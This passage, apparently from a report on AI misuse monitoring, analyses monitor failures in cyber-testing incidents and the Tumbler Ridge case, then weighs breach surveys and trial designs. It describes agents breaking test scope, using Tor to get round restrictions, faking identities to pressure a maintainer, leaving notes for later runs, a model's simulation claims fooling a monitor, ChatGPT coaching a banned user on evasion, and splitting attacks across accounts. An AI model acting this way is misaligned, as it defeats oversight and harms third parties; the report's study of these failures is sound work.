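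The cyber classifiers look best, but they would be hard to use in these tests because they also flagged the instructions at the start of each run, since those described an attack exercise. A monitor for hacking tests has to distinguish an attack on the fictional company from an attack on a real one, and a classifier that flags both would stop every test.

Auto mode mostly failed on the internal model, possibly because the run looked like an ordinary exercise and auto mode is instructed not to block intended exercises.

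The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is more worrying. This monitor reads the model's written reasoning along with its actions, and Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The monitor treated this as true and classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and replayed the same actions, the share flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor wouldn't solve the problem, because in the internal model's case the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't identified the harm in its reasoning. The two results suggest running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and reviewing anything that either run flags. That would roughly double the computation and raise more false alarms.

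Anthropic's staff made a mistake similar to the monitor's. They wrote in their July report that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise, and they based this largely on what Claude had said in its reasoning. After further experiments, the company concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims from the reasoning alone.

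### The alert at AISI

On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report*. They found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

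This is much better than discovery after several months, but the activity had already gone on for up to three days, and luck played a part in detecting it. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. If it had kept to ordinary web traffic, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

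A rate measured in one setting may also not apply to another. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs by various Claude models, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and it counted other unsanctioned actions as well as break-ins. Some of its prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going out of bounds. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

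### What the testers added

Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after learning about the incidents, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different kind of escape.

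The company also extended offline monitoring to nearly all of its internal use of agents. It now asks partners who test models with reduced safeguards to:

- block internet access by default, and check that the block works before every evaluation
- state which systems are in scope, in the form of an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that leaves its scope.

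AISI is introducing live monitoring of its tests and tighter network controls. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber testing, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process, but the statement Sabin quotes doesn't describe any new monitoring.

Anthropic says that automated checks on its training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) correctly flagged some environments as flawed, for example because a model could cheat in them. Human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

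### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings took place at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier. OpenAI has said that it banned the account in June 2025 over violent content and considered telling the police, but decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, its threshold at the time for reporting a user. It contacted the police after the shooting.

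OpenAI's detection worked, but how the company decided not to alert the police is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on lawsuits alleging that staff recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. The government of British Columbia has also sued in California over the failure to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

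The ban didn't end the attacker's use of ChatGPT, and OpenAI found a second account after the shooting. An investigation found that ChatGPT had given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). In one exchange, ChatGPT advised the attacker to "be clever about it", writes Follman (2026) in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*. The Canadian government said the findings raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and Follman was still waiting for the company's answers in late September, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

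If these accounts are right, OpenAI's monitoring failed twice more after the original decision. It didn't link the new account to the banned one, and it didn't stop the model from coaching a user on how to evade it.

In late February 2026, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its reporting rule more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time to be reported. It said it would have reported the account under the new rule. It also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly, but British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the company never delivered the reforms it promised.

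### Should providers report users to the police?

The case for reporting users to the police is that a ban protects only the provider's service. The banned user is as dangerous as before, and the provider now knows less about what they are doing. The police may know things the provider can't, such as whether the person owns guns or whether relatives have already called for help, so a violent conversation that looks ambiguous to OpenAI might look urgent to them. It is also hard to show from a chatbot's logs that a threat is "imminent", because someone planning an attack has no particular reason to tell the chatbot the date.

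However, most people who write about violence will never attack anyone. They may be novelists, angry teenagers, or people trying to deal with frightening thoughts. A police visit could be traumatic and occasionally dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. If users expect to be reported, some who most need to talk may stop, and some who are dangerous may move to an unmonitored model. A provider with users worldwide would also have to decide which police forces to trust, since some governments treat criticism as a threat.

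The threshold formula from earlier makes the disagreement a little more precise. Suppose that failing to prevent an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit. If a report would always prevent the attack, the provider should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying one out. But if the police could prevent only one attack in ten, failing to report is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and the threshold rises to about 1%. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities well from a conversation.

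Both thresholds would still send the police to many harmless people. At exactly 1%, 99 of every 100 reports would concern someone who wasn't going to attack. This is a strong argument against letting a classifier report users automatically, but a weaker one against reporting users after trained people have read the conversations and found them credible, as OpenAI staff allegedly did. On balance, a rule that requires credibility but not imminence seems better than the old one, provided that OpenAI publishes how many reports it makes and how many were justified.

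Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later. The police might have found no grounds to act, or the attacker's intentions might have changed in between. The case shows that a correct flag can fail to reach the people who might have used it, but not how many flagged users go on to commit violence.

### Tasks in harmless-looking pieces

In each of these cases, somebody held a record that could have revealed the problem. Sometimes, however, no single monitor receives enough of the activity to detect the problem.

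A group more careful than GTG-1002 could split its attacks into small tasks and also spread them over many accounts. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that an attacker is twice as likely as any other user to send each of ten requests. If the requests are independent and all come from one account, they multiply the odds that its user is an attacker by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The chance rises to about 9%, which is high enough to justify a closer look. If five accounts send two requests each, the odds for each account rise only by a factor of four, and the chance that its user is an attacker is about 0.04%.

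A monitor can miss many attacks even when it sees every part of them. Google's selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that Kramár and colleagues built up over several turns of one conversation. It would presumably do worse if attackers divided the work between accounts or companies.

Agents can also divide work among themselves. One agent in AISI's tests posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used these. Fortune reports that OpenAI's models helped each other through an internal message board before the Hugging Face break-in, without the company's knowledge. A monitor that checks each run separately may detect only an agent reading a web page or a note, which agents do all the time.

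One remedy is to score the combined record of linked accounts or runs instead of each piece separately. This is consistent with Glukhov and colleagues' advice to monitor users as well as text. To do this across companies, the companies would need to share the signs that link accounts, but not necessarily the conversations. Combined scoring would catch the five accounts in the example only if they had something in common.

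### Where monitors can't reach

Monitoring by providers does not cover open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, and a stricter provider may push more of its worst users towards them. Misuse can therefore fall on a monitored service while rising overall.

Monitoring can also miss incidents when nobody stores the traffic. Anthropic found its January break-in seven months afterwards because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. If it had applied its 30-day rule for customers' conversations to those tests, it would have deleted an unflagged transcript from January long before anyone looked. This drawback of short retention has to be weighed against the privacy of everyone whose conversations contain nothing wrong.

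A provider sees a user request code or a plan, but often doesn't see what the user does with it. The later steps may leave evidence with a bank, a shop, a website or a neighbour. In UK AISI's incident, the agent's malicious code failed because the project's human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

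## Surveys and comparisons of security outcomes

Case reports describe individual failures. Finding out whether monitoring reduces harm overall requires comparing organisations or platforms that have it with similar ones that don't. Three large surveys of security breaches are partly relevant, but their headline results don't include this comparison for monitoring of AI prompts and outputs.

### What to count

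A comparison needs an outcome that matters to the victims. The number of flags or bans won't do, because a monitor can produce plenty of both without preventing anything. Better candidates have problems of their own:

| Outcome | Meaning | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Successful attacks or misuse in a given period | Monitoring finds cases that would otherwise stay unknown |
| Losses | Money, data or injuries that result | A few huge cases can dominate the average |
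| Time to detection | From the start of an incident until somebody notices | Incidents that nobody notices don't count |
| Time to containment | From noticing an incident until it stops | It depends on the staff as well as the monitor |
| Repeat offences | Banned users who resume their misuse | A provider may not recognise them, or they may go elsewhere |

Time to detection is especially easy to misread. If a company finds ten incidents after 10 days each, its average is 10 days. If a new monitor also uncovers five that had been running for 200 days, the average rises to 73 days, even though the company is better off for finding them.

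### The $1.93 million saving

According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, breaches cost $1.93 million less on average at organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security than at those that used none. The average breach cost $4.99 million. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026), which sells security software, sponsored and analysed the research.

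This figure is about using AI to defend an organisation's computers in general, which a company could do extensively without screening a chatbot's prompts.

It also isn't clear that the AI caused the lower costs. IBM describes AI and automation as "delivering" the saving, but organisations that buy a lot of security AI may also have more staff, better backups and a rehearsed emergency plan.

Every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the comparison leaves out any breaches that AI prevented. Preventing small breaches can even raise the average cost per breach. If a company would have had ten breaches costing $100,000 each and one costing $5 million, and a monitor stops the ten small ones, the average rises from about $545,000 to $5 million even though the company has saved $1 million.

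The survey's findings on speed have a similar weakness. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives the average time to identify a breach as 183 days, plus 64 to contain it. Breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost $5.65 million on average, and shorter ones $4.32 million. SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to speed. But an intrusion that has spread through dozens of systems takes longer to clean up and would be expensive anyway.

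Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary of the survey, reports that attacks on AI systems made up 21% of all breaches, up from 13% a year earlier. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services. A prompt monitor would probably miss many of these attacks, since an attacker who finds an open database doesn't need to send the model a prompt.

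Of the organisations with an AI-related incident, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Judging whether the controls are linked to fewer incidents requires the same figure for organisations that had no such incident. If 92% of those also lacked the controls, incident rates would be the same with and without them.

One survey question covers something fairly close to monitoring AI inputs and outputs. Baker Donelson reports that 46% of organisations secure the accounts and keys that software uses in AI workflows, and that 36% of those organisations, or about 17% of the whole sample, monitor how the accounts and keys are used. The summary doesn't compare losses at the organisations that do this monitoring with losses at others.

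Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 68% of organisations had no governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI, which is employees' use of AI tools without approval. Baker Donelson applies the 68% only to organisations with an AI-related incident. The survey may well undercount incidents involving shadow AI, because organisations that can't detect it will have trouble reporting them.

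### A typical loss is much smaller

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* uses insurance claims instead of interviews. It covers about 70,000 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which roughly 38,000 had recorded losses. Half of the losses analysed were above $83,000, 10% above $920,000, and 2.5% above $5 million.

An organisation facing an $83,000 loss can't save $1.93 million. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because insurance claims leave out uninsured losses such as damage to reputation, and Verizon treats its figures as minimums. Still, losses at organisations of the same size are probably a better starting point than a global average for deciding whether a monitor is worth buying.

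Verizon's claims data classify policyholders by industry, revenue and country, but not by security controls. If insurers also recorded which customers monitor their AI systems, they could estimate losses without relying on the monitors' own flags.

### Verizon's breach records

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses case records rather than a questionnaire. Police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers contribute the cases. This edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries (Verizon, 2026). The researchers call it a sample of convenience, so its percentages may not hold for organisations in general.

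The main findings about workplace AI in Verizon's 2026 DBIR concern employees' use of it. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes its findings that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", and that 67% of users do so through non-corporate accounts. Verizon's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), at one point describes the 45% as employees who use unapproved AI, which seems to be a mistake.

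Shadow AI's share of detected non-malicious insider actions quadrupled in a year. Regular AI use tripled over the same period, from 15% to 45%, which may explain much of the rise. Closer monitoring by companies may also explain some of it.

Part of the evidence on attackers in Verizon's report comes from monitoring by Anthropic, which contributed results from its study of 832 banned accounts. The report is therefore not a fully independent check on how well providers catch misuse.

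### Monitored firms report more breaches

Unlike the other two, the British survey includes organisations that had no breach. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, produced for the UK's science and interior ministries (DSIT and the Home Office), covers a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. Between August and December 2025, researchers asked them about breaches or attacks in the previous 12 months, including attempts that their defences had stopped.

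| | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack | 43% | 65% | 69% |
| Did some security or user monitoring | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Required two-factor authentication | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |

Large businesses are bigger targets, and DSIT and the Home Office point out that smaller ones may also identify fewer attacks because their monitoring is less sophisticated. The association between monitoring and breaches in the first two rows therefore doesn't mean that monitoring causes breaches.

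This effect can hide the benefit of monitoring. For example, suppose two groups of companies would each suffer 100 successful attacks without monitoring. The first group's monitoring stops 40 and detects 80% of the remaining 60, so these companies report 48 incidents. The second group has no monitoring, and it notices and reports 30 of its 100. The monitored companies report 60% more incidents even though they suffered 40% fewer successful attacks.

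A comparison could also err the other way and overstate the benefit of monitoring. The lower rows of the table show that larger businesses are also much more likely to train their staff and require two-factor authentication. If monitored businesses lost less money per incident, the training might be the reason.

The figures for large businesses come from only 155 businesses, so the 69% has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) criticised the survey for not communicating this kind of uncertainty clearly enough.

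The survey included questions about AI for the first time. Of the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had a practice or process to manage its security risks, or about 7% of all businesses. A written policy would presumably count as such a practice, so the share of businesses that monitor prompts is probably smaller. The survey's list of attack types has no separate category for attacks on AI systems.

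### Incidents can lead to monitoring

Some organisations adopt monitoring because they have already had a security incident. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium and large businesses and high-income charities over several years. Organisations that had suffered an incident with a real impact were more likely to have improved their basic security controls by the next interview. Some interviewees described adding monitoring after an incident.

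The published analysis pools 1,247 organisations, each interviewed at least twice, and excludes phishing. Of the organisations that reported a harmful incident at the first interview, 57% reported another at the second, while only 16% of those that first reported no incident went on to report a harmful one.

Suppose that every organisation in the first group buys a monitor that halves its risk, and none in the second group does. About 28% of the monitored organisations would have another harmful incident, compared with 16% of the unmonitored ones, so the monitor would appear to increase risk even though it halved it.

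A simple before-and-after comparison can make the opposite error and overstate the benefit of monitoring. All the organisations in the first group had a harmful incident before the first interview, and 43% had none before the second. Some had improved their defences, but others were probably just luckier. If a company had sold all of them a useless monitor between the interviews, it could still have claimed a 43% fall in the number of organisations with harmful incidents.

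A more useful analysis would compare organisations of similar size and history to see whether those with more monitoring at the first interview reported fewer harmful incidents at the second. Even then, any difference could be because the monitored organisations were better run.

### Switching the monitor on and off

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems. A provider could switch on a new monitor for a randomly chosen half of its business customers, and for the rest three months later. Providers often enrol customers in batches already, so randomizing the order would add little work. The provider would have to measure incidents independently of the monitor, for instance by counting customers' disputes over charges that a thief ran up on their API key. Otherwise the monitored half would again report more incidents because the monitor detects more of them.

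Such a trial would need about 2,300 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming that 2% would normally suffer this kind of theft in three months and that the monitor halves the rate. With 500 customers in each group, there would be about 10 thefts without the monitor and 5 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. A large provider could run a big enough trial for stolen keys. No trial could be large enough for biological attacks, and deliberately leaving half the users unmonitored for them would be indefensible.

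The tests of coding agents come closer to this design than the surveys do. Trajectory Labs found that far fewer prompt injections succeeded with OpenAI's Auto-review on than off, but the attacks were simulated. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval counted serious harm in real use, but without random assignment. Bono's phishing trial assigned analysts at random, but it measured whether their verdicts were correct, not whether they prevented break-ins.

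None of these studies measures whether monitoring a model's inputs and outputs reduces harm to victims. The closest substitutes are Trajectory Labs' test, which addresses cause and effect, and Anthropic's session comparison, which addresses harm in actual use.

### Where banned users go

The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The firm argues this without measuring it, but it fits the case of the platform that began sending its biology questions to more permissive models.

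The remaining benefit of a ban depends on how many users move and how well the alternative works for them:

share of harm prevented = 1 − d × s

Here d is the share of banned users who carry on elsewhere, and s is the harm they do there as a fraction of the harm they would have done without the ban. If 70% carry on and do 60% as much harm with another model, the bans prevent 58% of the harm. A provider relying only on its own records would put the figure at 100%. If attackers move to an equally good model, s is 1 and the bans prevent only the harm that users who give up would have done.

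Providers could measure part of this by counting how many of the users banned in a given month reappear within 90 days under the same payment card, phone number or device. The count would be a minimum, because careful offenders change all three. To track users who move to another company, providers would have to match these details with each other, which raises the privacy problems already described.

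Deterrence is harder to measure because it leaves no record. Some people may never attempt fraud with a model because they know it is monitored. A provider could show a prominent notice about monitoring to a random half of new users and compare how often each half is flagged for misuse. But if flags were less frequent in the half that saw the notice, some users might have given up while others had learned to disguise their requests. Reports from victims would help to distinguish deterrence from evasion.

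### Payment fraud

Banks have a big advantage in measuring fraud because their customers complain. When a cardholder disputes a strange charge, the bank learns what its monitor missed and how much it cost.

Blocked payments don't produce complaints of this kind because no one loses money on them. To estimate how many of its flags are correct, a payment company can let a small random sample of suspicious payments through and wait for disputes. If it flags 10,000 payments of $100 each, lets 100 through, and 30 of those turn out to be fraudulent, then about 30% of its flags are correct. Blocking the rest prevents roughly $300,000 of fraud but also stops nearly 7,000 legitimate payments.

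Payment fraud also gives some evidence of displacement. After British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, fraud in shops fell, while fraud by phone and internet, where nobody checked the chip, rose. Online shopping was also growing, so the rise wasn't all due to criminals changing tactics. The chip checks identity rather than monitoring activity, but the same measurement problem applies to monitoring. A bank that counted only fraud in shops would have greatly overestimated the chip's benefit.

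These methods should carry over fairly well to stolen API keys, because the owner gets a bill and can dispute it. A provider could perhaps also let through a few requests that look like spam, but it can't responsibly do this with requests for help with weapons. Readers of an article planted in an influence operation may never learn that a model helped write it, so they would have no reason to complain to the provider.
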